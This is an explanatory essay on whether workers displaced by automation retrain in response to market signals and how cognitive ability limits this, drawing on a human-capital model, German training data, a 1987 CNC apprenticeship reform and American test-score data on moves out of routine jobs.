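# Market-driven reskilling after automation, and how differences in cognitive ability limit it

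## The claim that workers will retrain, and how ability could limit it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Economists call a worker displaced when they lose a job because employers no longer want a person to do the work. Reskilling, or retraining, means learning the skills of a different job, in a course or at work. Upskilling means getting better at the job one already has.

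A common view is that displaced workers will respond to changes in wages and vacancies by learning to do the work that remains. Total employment grew through the earlier waves of automation, so new jobs did appear. But this doesn't show that displaced workers took those jobs, because total employment can also rise when school leavers fill them while displaced workers retire early or settle for worse pay.

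### The market argument and the people who make it

The argument is that prices, including wages, guide workers into new jobs. If software takes over most of the work of processing invoices, employers advertise fewer clerical vacancies and stop raising clerical pay. Firms that save money on invoices cut their prices or expand, and their customers have more to spend. Some employers then begin to compete for nurses, electricians or people who can run the new software. These changes in wages, vacancies and layoffs are called market signals because workers can learn from them where employers want labour. A clerk who sees pay in those jobs rise further above clerical pay has a reason to retrain, and nobody has to decide in advance which jobs people should train for.

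Much of the argument's appeal lies there, since people who try to decide in advance tend to get it wrong. Thierer (2023), in *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, collects the failures. In 2013 researchers at Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and they ranked insurance underwriting as the riskiest occupation and recreational therapy as the safest. Nine years later the number of underwriters had grown by 16.4 percent and the number of recreational therapists had fallen by 8.9 percent. A planner who trusted the ranking would have steered people out of a growing occupation and into a shrinking one. (Across all occupations the riskier ones did lose slightly more jobs, so the ranking was poor rather than worthless.)

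Thierer expects "learning by doing", rather than planning, to be the most common response of both workers and firms. He borrows the idea from the economist James Bessen, who ran a desktop publishing business in the early 1980s and found that classrooms could teach little of what he and his staff needed to know. Their knowledge was specific to the software and the firm, and they picked it up by working. Thierer's best evidence comes from computer-controlled machine tools, which spread through American factories from the 1970s. Economists who studied them found that total employment rose and that workers in the affected industries went back to school. Thierer grants that the process can be "messy and gut wrenching" for many people. He proposes removing the obstacles they face, above all the occupational licences that keep people from entering a trade or practising it in another state.

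One of Thierer's cases shows the weak point in the claim that workers will retrain. Before electronic computers, the American space programme and other employers hired people as "calculators" to work out hard mathematical problems by hand. Machines took over that work, and Thierer says the calculators went on to build better machines without a government programme to guide them. But employers had picked these people for exceptional skill with numbers, so they are the displaced workers one would most expect to retrain well. Their success is a poor guide to how well a filing clerk or a packer will retrain.

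Others make the same case. Solon and Gramm argue in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, that new technology frees labour for higher-valued work and that government attempts to ease the move have done little for the workers who make it. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the evidence so far does not show broad job losses from AI. Her testimony, *AI and the American Workforce*, adds the tax code to Thierer's list of obstacles. A firm can deduct the full cost of a machine at once, but the tax code caps favourable treatment of training at 5,250 dollars per employee and often denies it when the training prepares someone for a new role.

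Firms that build and sell AI also fund retraining. In June 2026 Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that will test ways of moving workers into new jobs. Its anchor partners are Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It had secured over half of a planned billion dollars, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). According to Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026), Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company moves junior legal staff between departments and teaches them to use AI, and that the same could be done with almost any job.

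RAISE US promotes retraining but does not rely on markets alone. It plans apprenticeships, wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job) and incentives for employers to retrain staff they would otherwise lay off. David Autor, an MIT economist on its advisory board, says of the American response to Chinese imports that "get a new job" is "not a viable policy". There is also reason to ask how the sponsors benefit, since Fortune (2026) warned that the coalition could give cover to companies that disrupt jobs while resisting rules that would hold them to account.

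Thierer and Raimondo disagree about how much help workers need, but both assume that a displaced worker can learn the new job once the obstacles are gone.

### The doubters

The economist Edoardo Campanella disputed that premise in 2018, in Project Syndicate's *The Cognitive Limits of Lifelong Learning*. He argued that "our own minds" hold workers back more than robots do. People overestimate what they might lose from a change and underestimate what they might gain. Fluid abilities, meaning working memory, abstract reasoning and the handling of unfamiliar material, begin to decline at around age 20 and fall substantially after middle age. Crystallised abilities, which Campanella connects with communication and management, keep improving, but most training courses draw on fluid abilities. He concluded that only the most highly educated workers can be expected to retrain on their own, and their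 jobs were usually not at risk.

That last point now looks dated. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a market-friendly think tank, Orrell (2025) expects AI to squeeze clerical, administrative and research jobs in offices, many of which graduates hold. The rest of Campanella's article is mostly about age, despite its title, and decline with age cannot explain why two 45-year-old clerks fare differently. The psychologist Margaret Beier is also less pessimistic about age than Campanella. According to Frueh (2025), in *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*, she told a National Academies webinar that older people can do as well as younger ones when they direct their own learning, but often need more time and effort.

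Orrell expects "the most talented, well-rounded, and adaptable" to prosper and the less talented to struggle to find and keep good jobs. He reasons by analogy from factory automation, where some highly skilled workers moved up to supervise robots and many of the less skilled left for other sectors. He also allows that AI might teach low-ability workers things that make them more valuable to employers, which would reduce their disadvantage.

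Kashkarov's *RBTC and Human Capital* (2022), a working paper from the economics institute CERGE-EI in Prague, models how ability could limit retraining. RBTC is routine-biased technological change, in which machines replace labour in routine occupations (jobs made mostly of repeated tasks that follow rules, such as clerical or assembly work) and raise the value of labour in abstract ones, such as engineering and management. Kashkarov argues that people with low learning ability find it harder to build up skill, so they can be stuck outside the abstract occupations just when pay there rises, and the gains go mainly to people who were already better placed.

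### From signal to job

Market-driven reskilling takes several steps. A market signal has to appear, and the worker has to notice it, judge that training would be worthwhile, enrol, learn the new work, and persuade an employer to hire them. Workers can drop out at any point, often for reasons unrelated to ability.

The signals that should prompt workers to retrain can appear late, or reach other people first. Employers usually find it easier to stop hiring than to lay people off, so young people who cannot get into an occupation may learn of its decline well before those who already work in it. Palagashvili finds the clearest signs of concern about AI among workers entering highly exposed occupations, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, though she is uncertain how much of this AI has caused. Some of the growing jobs may not have a name yet. Thierer cites an MIT finding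 that 63 percent of the jobs Americans held in 2018 were in occupational titles that had not been "invented" in 1940.

Noticing and judging both take information and emotional steadiness. Campanella notes that losing a job often brings depression and hopelessness, which make it harder to weigh an uncertain return years away. Enrolling takes money and an accessible course. Rachel Lipson of Harvard's Project on Workforce, who spoke at the same webinar as Beier, said the United States spends about 0.1 percent of GDP on active labour market policy (public help with finding and training for work), second to last among the rich countries of the OECD.

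An employer with a choice of applicants may turn down someone who has learned the work well but lacks a degree, a licence or two years' experience. Andrew Weaver, a labour scholar whom Thierer cites, thinks that the real problem is poor coordination between workers and employers, and that talk of low skills distracts from it. Workers can instead work for themselves, but they still need customers. Palagashvili finds that self-employment without staff is growing fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

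Small losses at each step add up. If four in five workers get through each of the five steps that follow the signal, only about one in three ends up in a new job (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if everyone who enrols could in principle learn the work. A low retraining rate is therefore weak evidence about workers' capacity to retrain.

Ability most directly affects the learning step. It also affects the earlier decision to retrain, because a person who expects to learn slowly has less reason to begin.

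### Learning ability and the decision to retrain

Economists call the knowledge and skills that make a person's work worth paying for human capital. The word "capital" marks the idea that learning is an investment, in which a person gives up time and money now for higher pay later. The standard way to model the investment goes back to the economist Yoram Ben-Porath, who published it in 1967. In words:

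next year's skill = this year's skill + *a* × a function of skill, time and money

or, in symbols,

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *a* · *F*(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *h* is the person's skill in year *t*, *s* is the share of the year spent learning, and *m* is the money spent on learning. *F* rises with all three, usually at a diminishing rate, so doubling the time spent learning less than doubles the skill gained. The multiplier *a* is learning ability, meaning how much new skill a person gets from a given amount of time and money. Some versions also subtract a little skill each year for what people forget or what goes out of date.

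In these models, a worker's pay is their skill times the price employers pay for a unit of it. Automation lowers the price of routine skills and raises the price of abstract ones, and this change is the market signal. Everyone in an occupation faces the same price change, but how they respond depends on their ability *a* and current skill *h*. Because *h* is an input to *F*, people who already know more also learn faster. Someone who left school early with weak arithmetic will struggle on an accounting course even with an ordinary *a*.

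Suppose that training costs a worker one year's pay for each year it takes, that it then raises pay by 20 percent, and that the worker has 15 working years left. A worker who needs one year of training gives up one year's pay and then earns an extra 20 percent for 14 years, which adds up to 2.8 years' pay, for a net gain of 1.8 years' pay. A worker who needs two and a half years gives up 2.5 years' pay and earns the extra 20 percent for 12.5 years, which adds up to 2.5 years' pay, so the net gain is zero. If we also count the risk of failing the course, the second worker is better off not retraining. Not retraining can therefore be a rational choice for someone who has seen and understood the market signal.

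The gain from retraining depends as much on how many working years a person has left as on how fast they learn. The table shows the net gain from the same training, measured in years of the worker's old pay.

| Time needed to learn the new job | 5 working years left | 15 working years left | 30 working years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | −1.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 years | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
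| 4 years | −3.8 | −1.8 | 1.2 |

A quick learner near retirement loses by retraining while a slow learner in their thirties gains, so looking only at who retrained could easily lead someone to mistake an effect of age for an effect of ability, or the reverse. Most people also prefer money now to money later. If a worker values each year's pay at 5 percent less than the previous year's, the break-even length of training with 15 working years left falls from two and a half years to a little under two.

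The example assumes that the old job still exists. Suppose instead that it is gone, and that the best work the person can get without training pays 30 percent less. Retraining now beats the alternative for anyone who can finish in about six years, and the learner who needs two and a half comes out 4.5 years' pay ahead. This supports the market argument, because a strong enough signal gives slow learners a reason to train too. But a worker whose job is gone has also lost the income that would have paid for the training. Models of occupational choice combine this lost pay with fees and time into a switching cost, and workers who cannot borrow against future wages may be unable to cover it, whatever their ability.

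### What tests of cognitive ability measure

Nobody can observe *a* directly, so researchers use test scores instead. Cognitive ability tests include several kinds of problems, such as completing patterns, explaining words or solving arithmetic puzzles. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others. Psychologists treat what the results have in common as an estimate of how well a person reasons, learns and solves problems.

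A test score has meaning only in comparison with other people's scores. Someone at the 30th percentile did as well as or better than 30 percent of a reference group. IQ points express the same ranking on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ of 85 is roughly the 16th percentile. Going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 IQ points, while going from the 1st to the 10th takes about 16, so ten percentiles near the bottom can cover a much wider range of performance than ten in the middle. The same person may also score a few points higher or lower on another day.

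Many economists use the Armed Forces Qualification Test, or AFQT, a reading and mathematics test that the US military uses to select recruits, grouping their percentile scores into categories. Kashkarov measures ability using AFQT scores from a large survey that has followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 through their working lives. He found that the scores, recorded when participants were young, still predicted their occupations decades later, and concluded that the test captures "largely immutable" characteristics.

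The evidence supports a weaker claim. A score can predict a career because the test picks up lasting differences in aptitude, differences in the quality of schooling, or differences in family income and the chance of getting a degree. Schools teach reading and mathematics. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, who pooled studies covering more than 600,000 people in 2018, estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. An AFQT score therefore combines *a* and *h* as they stood in late adolescence. When low scorers retrain less often than high scorers, some of the gap may reflect slower learning, some a weaker start, and some the lack of money and credentials that often goes with both.

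### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that ability limits retraining may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Some workers lose from automation, and hardly anyone denies it. Sean Higgins, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), another free-market think tank, accepts that those who cannot adapt will fall behind, but calls the worry "probably overblown". Workers can also lose for reasons unrelated to ability. A skilled machinist who retrains easily but ends up earning three quarters of the old wage has lost, and records of earnings before and after displacement are enough to show that loss.

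The claim here is that, among people of the same age, schooling and financial means who face the same shock, those with lower cognitive test scores on average take longer to learn new work or move to better work less often. In the worked example, low scorers take two and a half years and high scorers take one. If the claim is true, longer courses and income during training can make up much of the difference, at added cost. Testing it requires comparing high and low scorers who are alike in these other respects, which few data sets allow.

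A stronger claim is that some people cannot be retrained for the work that remains, meaning that no affordable amount of teaching would make an employer want to hire them. Whether this is true depends on the jobs as well as the people. It is less likely to be true if automation leaves plenty of care, cleaning and building work than if it leaves mostly abstract occupations. Employers can also reduce the ability a job requires by splitting it into simpler parts or giving workers better tools.

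Ordinary employment records cannot settle that last claim, because they list a worker who turns down a two-and-a-half-year course after deciding it isn't worthwhile and a worker who could never have passed it the same way, as people who did not retrain. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which someone else pays for the training and living costs, and slow learners get the time they need.

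## Germany: who notices the risk and who gets training

German data are unusually good on the first steps towards retraining, which are noticing that a job is at risk, wanting training, and finding someone willing to provide it. Researchers can link surveys of workers and firms to social security records that follow the same people for decades. Because the state sets the content of apprenticeships, they also know what each year's new apprentices learned.

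### What workers believe about their own jobs

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports an online survey of 3,012 employed Germans from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Each respondent picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what percentage of its core tasks machines could do. The economists compared the guesses with estimates from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, whose experts had judged which core tasks of each occupation a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do on its own. The institute's estimate is 100 percent for administrative employees and zero for social workers.

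When asked what share of their core tasks machines could do, about two thirds of respondents guessed too low, a fifth guessed too high, and only 11 percent came within five points of the estimate. Workers in occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks were furthest off, with a median guess of 30 percent against a median estimate of 75 percent. In the remaining occupations, the median guess was 20 percent and the median estimate 25 percent, so guesses were similar in both groups although the estimates differed widely.

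A low guess of automation risk can be reasonable, because the official figure counts every core task equally, however little time a worker spends on it, and covers what machines could do rather than what employers plan to buy. The Oxford ranking that put insurance underwriters at the top shows how far off such estimates can be. But the German measure has predicted fairly well which occupations grow, so workers who don't know about it lack useful information.

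A randomly chosen group of respondents then read one sentence giving the official figure for their occupation, with a simple chart. Afterwards, all respondents said how likely they were, within two years, to take at least 120 hours of further training (courses that improve skills, usually for the present job) or to retrain for another occupation. Among people in highly automatable occupations, the information raised the average stated likelihood of further training from 37.6 to about 42 percent, and of retraining from 25.6 to about 31 percent. It made no clear difference in less automatable occupations, where the stated likelihood of further training was already 44 percent.

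The response came from people without the school certificate that gives access to university. Their stated likelihood of further training rose by 4.4 points, which removed nearly all of the five-point gap between them and better-educated respondents, and their likelihood of retraining rose by 4.7 points. Better-educated respondents did not react. Less educated people more often work in automatable occupations, so this is partly the same result. Still, they planned less training partly because they did not know how exposed their jobs were, which is unrelated to how fast they learn. People over 60 did not react either, as expected so close to retirement at 67.

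Respondents gave these answers minutes after reading a sentence, and Lergetporer and colleagues leave open whether anyone later enrolled. Those in highly automatable occupations would give up on average 9 percent of their wage during a course, or 11.6 percent once they knew the official figure. Among those not shown the figure, more than half would give up nothing. When asked which occupation they would retrain for, informed respondents named jobs that were no less automatable than the ones uninformed respondents named, and informed respondents in highly automatable jobs leaned slightly towards lower-paid ones. A warning about automation gives people a reason to leave a job but, unlike wages and vacancies, does not show them which jobs are better.

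Dutch evidence suggests that beliefs matter less than this experiment implies. In *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,719 employees and found that exposed workers trained less because they had weaker intentions to learn and saw fewer opportunities to do so. Differences in how they perceived automation did not explain the gap. The two results are compatible. If people in safe and exposed jobs hold much the same beliefs, as they did in Germany, beliefs cannot explain why one group trains less, but correcting them might still get some people to act.

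More than three quarters of the German respondents agreed that training was useful for keeping up with change. When asked what stood in the way, 45 percent named money, 45 percent a lack of support from their employer and 35 percent a lack of time, and the information about automation changed none of these answers.

### Jobs that come with little training

Employers matter so much because 72 percent of further training in Germany takes place inside companies, according to Lergetporer and colleagues. An in-company course lasts 29 hours on average, compared with 153 for the job-related courses that people take on their own, so most of what official figures count as training is far too short to teach a new occupation.

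*The effect of automation technology on workers' training participation* (Heß, Janssen and Leber, 2023) found that workers whose jobs machines could take over were 15 percentage points less likely to train than other workers. The gap was widest among men and people with medium qualifications. Most of it came from lower participation in computing and soft-skills courses, and almost all of it was in courses that firms pay for. Exposed workers paid for their own training about as often as other workers, but their employers offered them less money and less help.

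Workers in highly exposed occupations train less at least partly because of the job itself, not only because of who they are. Heß and colleagues followed people who changed occupation and found that those who left such occupations began to train more, while those who entered them trained less. Leavers might train more because anyone starting a new job has things to learn, but that can't explain why people entering exposed occupations trained less.

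Another check comes from a related chapter by Silke Anger, Heß, Janssen and Leber, summarised by ROA, a labour-market research centre at Maastricht University. It uses data on 3,246 employees aged 25 to 60, including their reading and mathematics test results. About 27 percent of workers in the most routine jobs had taken a course in the past year, compared with 41 percent of other workers. Controlling for education narrowed this 14-point gap to 12 points, and adding the test results barely changed it. Education and other characteristics related to ability accounted for about 6 percent of the gap. Employers' offers of paid courses and of time to attend them accounted for about 30 percent, and firms' general policies on paying for training accounted for another 12 percent.

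That is good evidence against the idea that exposed workers go untrained mainly because they are slow learners. It is weaker evidence about why employers behave this way. An offer to pay for a course is very close to the course itself, so it isn't surprising that one predicts the other. Anger and colleagues think firms see little point in training people they expect to replace. But the data also fit another explanation, that a manager may hold back an offer because they doubt the worker would learn much. A reading test taken years earlier or later may not pick up what the manager saw.

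### Firms that reorganise and retrain

Some employers retrain the people whose tasks they automate. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) links a survey of West German firms to the work histories of all their employees. Between 1992 and 2010 the share of workers in routine occupations fell from 41.6 to 32.4 percent, and at least four fifths of the fall happened inside surviving firms. Who was affected therefore depended largely on what firms did with their own staff.

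Every three years the survey asked firms whether they had made any of four changes: passing responsibility down to lower levels, introducing teamwork, setting up profit centres (units that keep their own accounts), or merging or restructuring departments. Battisti and colleagues used the number of changes as their measure of technological and organisational change. The measure covers offices and shops as well as factories, and it correlates with spending on computers. But it also counts reorganisations unrelated to machines, so the results may understate what happens when software takes over most of a job.

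Three years after their firms reorganised, routine workers were about as likely to be working as similar workers elsewhere, and they earned about as much. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large average losses. Workers in the reorganised firms were also more likely to have moved up into abstract occupations, for example from warehouse work to technician or data processing specialist. Three quarters of these extra moves were within the same firm.

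Few routine workers moved up, though. In an average three-year period, about 29 in every 1,000 moved to an abstract occupation, and each organisational change added one or two more. Battisti and colleagues stress that 69 percent of the moves out of routine work caused by reorganisation were upward, but reorganisation moved only about two in every 1,000 workers out of routine work, and that estimate is not clearly different from zero. Over six years, the effect on upward moves was only slightly larger, most of the extra moves now led to a different firm, and moves down into manual jobs had also become more common. Abstract jobs paid about a third more than routine ones, but workers who moved up saw their pay rise by only 3.7 percent over three years, against 2.3 percent for those who stayed in routine work.

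Firms that reorganised also trained more. The table, which uses the figures of Battisti and colleagues, divides workers by their qualifications.

| Highest qualification | Share of workers in training | Rise with each organisational change | Rise relative to the starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vocational or university qualification | 7.5% | 0.8 points | 11% |
| Apprenticeship | 18.4% | 2.5 points | 14% |
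| University degree | 22.8% | 3.0 points | 13% |

Training rates rose least in percentage points for the least qualified workers, and their increase is only marginally significant. Relative to each group's starting rate, the increases were similar. Reorganising firms seem to have trained a larger share of every group without changing the order of the groups.

Routine workers were more likely to move up in firms that already trained many apprentices, presumably because those firms had instructors and workshops available. They were also more likely to move up in firms that recognised a union. German unions advise on training and run subsidised courses. A worker with the same aptitude would therefore have had better chances in some firms than in others.

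Workers aged 55 to 59 were the exception. Each organisational change lowered the share of routine workers in this group who were still working three years later by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 42 percent, and did nothing to help them move up. Most who left never returned to work. The same happened to older people in abstract jobs, and graduates lost as much as people without qualifications. Routine workers aged 50 to 54 moved up in response to reorganisation nearly as often as those in their thirties and forties.

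Battisti and colleagues think that training someone close to retirement may not be worthwhile, and that older people may find the new skills harder to learn. The pattern fits the first explanation better. If slow learning were the main obstacle, a degree should have given some protection, since graduates have shown they can learn from books and courses. A gradual decline in ability also would not produce such a sharp break in the mid-fifties, but approaching early retirement could.

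Evidence is mixed on whether new technology leads employers to train more. IAB (2025), the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, found that from 1997 to 2019 German firms that had invested in computing trained a larger share of their staff in skilled work. But IZA's *Do digital technologies complement or substitute employee training?* (2023) reports that firms in one study spent less on training per employee after they adopted modern digital technologies. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, expect firms that adopt generative AI to cut back on training, which could affect people at the start of their careers. One possible explanation for the mixed evidence is that firms that rearrange their staff have to teach those who stay, while firms that buy software to do the task itself have less to teach. None of these studies tests this directly.

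Workers may gain little from training that accompanies a new technology. *Technological Change and Returns to Training* (2023), a study of German panel data, found that training was generally associated with higher wages and more secure jobs. But people who trained while their workplace brought in new technology were no better off than people who had experienced neither training nor new technology.

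### What happened when new entrants had the skill and incumbents did not

A 1987 German reform shows how a lack of retraining can harm incumbents, the people already working in an occupation. Before the reform, apprentice metal machinists learned to drill, turn or mill on one kind of manual machine. Computer numerical control (CNC) machines combined these operations and ran them from a program, so the operator had to write and debug code. The reform changed the apprenticeship curriculum, which is binding on every German firm. Apprentices now had to spend at least eight weeks learning to program CNC machines and at least 26 weeks working on non-manual machines, and to produce a part on a CNC machine in their final exam. Many small firms could not teach this and sent their apprentices to special centres. The first machinists with the new training entered the labour market in 1991.

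*The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) compares 9,075 machinists with 10,846 metal mechanics. The machinists had finished their apprenticeships between 1984 and 1989, just too early to learn to program computer-controlled (CNC) machines. The mechanics assemble parts, and the new machines did not change their work. Both groups had similar schooling, belonged to the same union, and had learned their trades in the same firms in the same years. If machinists' pay fell behind mechanics' pay only after 1991, the most likely reason is that younger machinists who could program had arrived.

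Up to 2010 the machinists lost a total of about 70 percent of one year's pay, compared with what they would otherwise have earned, or around 3 or 4 percent a year over twenty years. The loss came mostly from slower wage growth, and few were out of work for long. Some missed promotions, some changed occupation within the same firm, and some left metalworking for the service sector, often for low-paid jobs. Better software made CNC machines much easier to program from the late 1990s, but the losses lasted, perhaps because a missed promotion early on holds back pay for decades.

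These workers were mostly in their twenties when the new machinists arrived, so they had decades to recover the cost of retraining, and apprentices learned the new skill in less than a year. To explain why some workers still didn't learn it, Janssen and Mohrenweiser point to the wages that a full-time worker gives up while training, and to employers, who could now hire a young machinist with the skill instead of paying to teach an older one.

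A rough calculation suggests that the first reason could be enough. An incumbent who took 34 weeks off without pay to match the new curriculum would have given up about 65 percent of a year's pay to avoid losing about 70 percent spread over two decades. Almost anyone would prefer the loss, since it comes later and in small amounts. If the eight weeks of programming had been enough, the cost would have been about 15 percent of a year's pay, and retraining would have been well worth it. The real cost was probably between the two, because much of the other 26 weeks was ordinary production work that an employer would pay for. The 70 percent is also an average that includes machinists who picked up CNC on the job, so those who never learned it probably lost more.

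The case is useful for the question of ability because ability played so little part in dividing winners from losers. The new machinists differed from the incumbents because they trained in the same occupation a few years later, after the state had changed the curriculum. Janssen and Mohrenweiser had no test scores, so they can't say whether quicker learners among the incumbents escaped the losses.

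This was not limited to metalworking. Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) collected nearly all German vocational curricula over five decades and linked changes in them to breakthrough technologies. Workers who trained under an updated curriculum earned more than those with outdated skills, and the wages of older incumbents fell. A later version of the paper, *Expertise at Work*, attributes two thirds of the decline in routine content in vocational training to such updates, so much of the adjustment came through people who had not yet started work.

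### What the surveys can show about ability

The OECD's survey of adult skills, PIAAC, tests literacy and numeracy in people aged 16 to 65 and asks about their jobs and training. Adults who score higher generally get more training. *Continuous vocational education and training and new technologies* (Stöckl and Struck, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people with more qualifications do too. But high scorers also tend to hold jobs in which everyone gets more training. TECHNEQUALITY, a European research project, used PIAAC to separate the effect of the job from that of the person as far as it could. Among workers with similar measured characteristics and workplaces, those doing routine tasks trained less in 14 countries, including Germany, and those doing abstract tasks trained more in every country studied.

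In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PIAAC data on more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries, collected between 2011 and 2017, and estimated each worker's automation risk from the tasks they reported doing. They reweighted the untrained workers to match the trained ones in numeracy, education and many other characteristics. After this adjustment, trained workers' automation risk was 4.7 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 46 percent, and they earned about 8 percent more per hour. The differences were larger for longer courses. A revised version, *Firm Training, Automation, and Wages*, puts the reduction in risk at 3.8 points and finds it similar across education groups.

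The reduction was not much smaller for people with little education, as it should have been if only able people could benefit from training. One objection is that employers choose whom to train. A firm that has already decided to promote someone may send them on a course as part of the promotion, and the effect of the promotion is then mistaken for the effect of the course. Germany surveyed its participants again three and a half years later, so Falck and colleagues could account for each person's earlier tasks and training. The estimate shrank only slightly when they did. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a manager can notice a promising worker at any time.

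A low scorer who gets no training may be in a job where nobody gets any. People who moved out of exposed jobs then trained more, and test scores have only a small effect on the training gap. Both findings suggest that many low scorers would train if their employer offered it. But more training would not necessarily teach them an abstract occupation. The typical company course lasts less than a week, and only about three routine workers in a hundred moved up in three years. These German data don't show what would happen if firms put the other 97 through a long course.

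Comparing people in the same kind of job may even hide part of ability's effect on training. If low scorers end up in routine jobs because they did badly at school, and routine jobs come with little training, then ability affects training through the choice of job. An economist who compares only people in similar jobs will then conclude that ability hardly matters. The German test scores can't settle this, because the survey tested adults who had been working for years, and their scores may partly reflect what they learned at work. Researchers need scores from before people started working to see how ability shapes their careers.

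## American men in routine jobs: who moved up, by test score

Unlike the German data, the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) includes test scores from before most participants' careers had properly begun. Participants took the AFQT around 1980, when they were between 16 and 24. Interviewers then kept asking them what jobs they held as computers became cheap and employers cut back on routine work.

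### Ten years after a routine job

Kashkarov used the men in the survey's nationally representative sample, from age 23 to 57. He dropped the years in which a man worked very few hours or earned almost nothing, which left 3,003 men and 32,476 records of their occupations. Because older teenagers and people in their twenties tend to do better on the test than 16-year-olds, he measured each man's score relative to the usual score for his age at testing. He then used this measure to split the men into four equal groups, or quartiles.

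Kashkarov classifies sales, clerical, craft, factory and labouring jobs as routine; professional, managerial and technical jobs as abstract; and jobs such as cleaning and waiting at tables as service work. For every man in a routine job in a given year, he looked up the man's occupation two and ten years later. The table sums his figures by where the men ended up.

| Men who started in a routine job | Lowest quartile | Second | Third | Highest quartile |
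|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an abstract job ten years later | 5.4% | 13.7% | 20.1% | 36.0% |
| In a routine job on all three dates | 84.8% | 78.6% | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| Back in a routine job after a spell elsewhere | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| In a service job ten years later | 6.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Men in the highest quartile of test scores were six to seven times as likely as men in the lowest to be in an abstract job ten years later. The chance rose at every step up in score, so the gap does not come from a few exceptional men at the top. Moves up became rarer with age in every quartile, but high scorers still made more of them than low scorers in their late forties and early fifties. Most men, including more than half of the highest scorers, stayed in routine jobs.

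Low scorers who moved up also fell back more often. Only 2.5 percent of the lowest quartile had reached an abstract job within two years, and 40 percent of those men were in one at ten years. In the highest quartile, 18 percent had moved within two years, and 77 percent of them were in abstract work at ten years. Among men who began in abstract jobs, about 24 percent of the lowest quartile were doing routine work ten years later, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest.

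Men from the lowest test-score quartile who moved up earned about 25 percent more at the end of the ten years than men from the same quartile who stayed in routine jobs. The difference was 28 percent in the highest quartile and about 6 percent in the second, which is not clearly different from zero. Kashkarov adjusted for age, year and race but not for earlier earnings, so some of the gap may have existed before the move.

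### A model in which only skill keeps men out

Kashkarov then built a model to work out what these differences did to pay. Each simulated man starts at 18 with three random endowments: a learning ability, a stock of abstract skill, and a talent for routine work. Men who learn quickly also tend to start with more abstract skill. Every year until 58 a man divides his time between working and learning, and his pay between spending and learning. His abstract skill grows by the Ben-Porath rule, while his routine skill simply follows his age. Chance events push both up or down a little, and he takes whichever job pays more. Leaving chance aside, he chooses abstract work when

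*h*ₐ ≥ (*P*ᵣ / *P*ₐ) × *h*ᵣ

where *h*ₐ and *h*ᵣ are his abstract and routine skill, and *P*ₐ and *P*ᵣ are what employers pay for a unit of each. If the price of routine skill falls or the price of abstract skill rises, the right-hand side shrinks and a man with less abstract skill finds it worthwhile to cross over. A quick learner who starts with little abstract skill can work in a routine job while he studies and switch later. A slow learner with a talent for routine work may never have a reason to study at all.

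A wage is the product of skill and its price, so Kashkarov had to separate the two to estimate the prices. He assumed that people near the end of their careers stop adding to their skill, so changes in the average pay of workers around their fifties reflect only the price. By this method, the price of abstract skill rose by about 18 percent between 1976 and 2019, and the price of routine skill fell by about 17 percent. In the model, a man in 1976 needed 70 units of abstract skill for every 100 of routine skill to make the switch worthwhile. At 2019 prices, he would have needed about 49.

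He chose the remaining values so that the simulated men resembled the real ones in pay, inequality and moves between occupations by quartile. Because he fitted the model to that pattern, it isn't separate evidence that ability governs who moves up. It is useful for the experiments he could run with it.

In one experiment Kashkarov froze both prices at their 1979 level. Judging by the difference from the full model, the price changes account for up to 10.8 percent of earnings inequality (the variance of the logarithm of earnings) at the end of working life and up to 28.6 percent of the rise in the abstract wage premium, the gap in average pay between abstract and routine jobs. When he instead gave every man the same three endowments, about three quarters of the inequality at age 55 disappeared. Differences already present at 18 therefore mattered far more for inequality than the change in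 demand. This second experiment does not isolate the effect of learning ability, because it equalised all three endowments at once.

He also let prices change as they actually did but kept the men to the plans they would have followed had prices stayed constant. The abstract wage premium was then 35.5 percentage points higher than in the full model. When the men could respond, men in every quartile learned more abstract skill and more of them moved up, which held the premium down.

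In the model, a former clerk who becomes a manager lowers average pay in abstract jobs because he has less abstract skill than the people already there. He does not lower any other manager's pay, because prices are set outside the model. Kashkarov's 2024 dissertation, *Essays on Human Capital, Inequality and Technological Change*, attributes the effect to routine workers with higher learning ability. The two accounts are consistent if the men who moved learned faster than those who stayed in routine jobs but had less abstract skill than their new colleagues.

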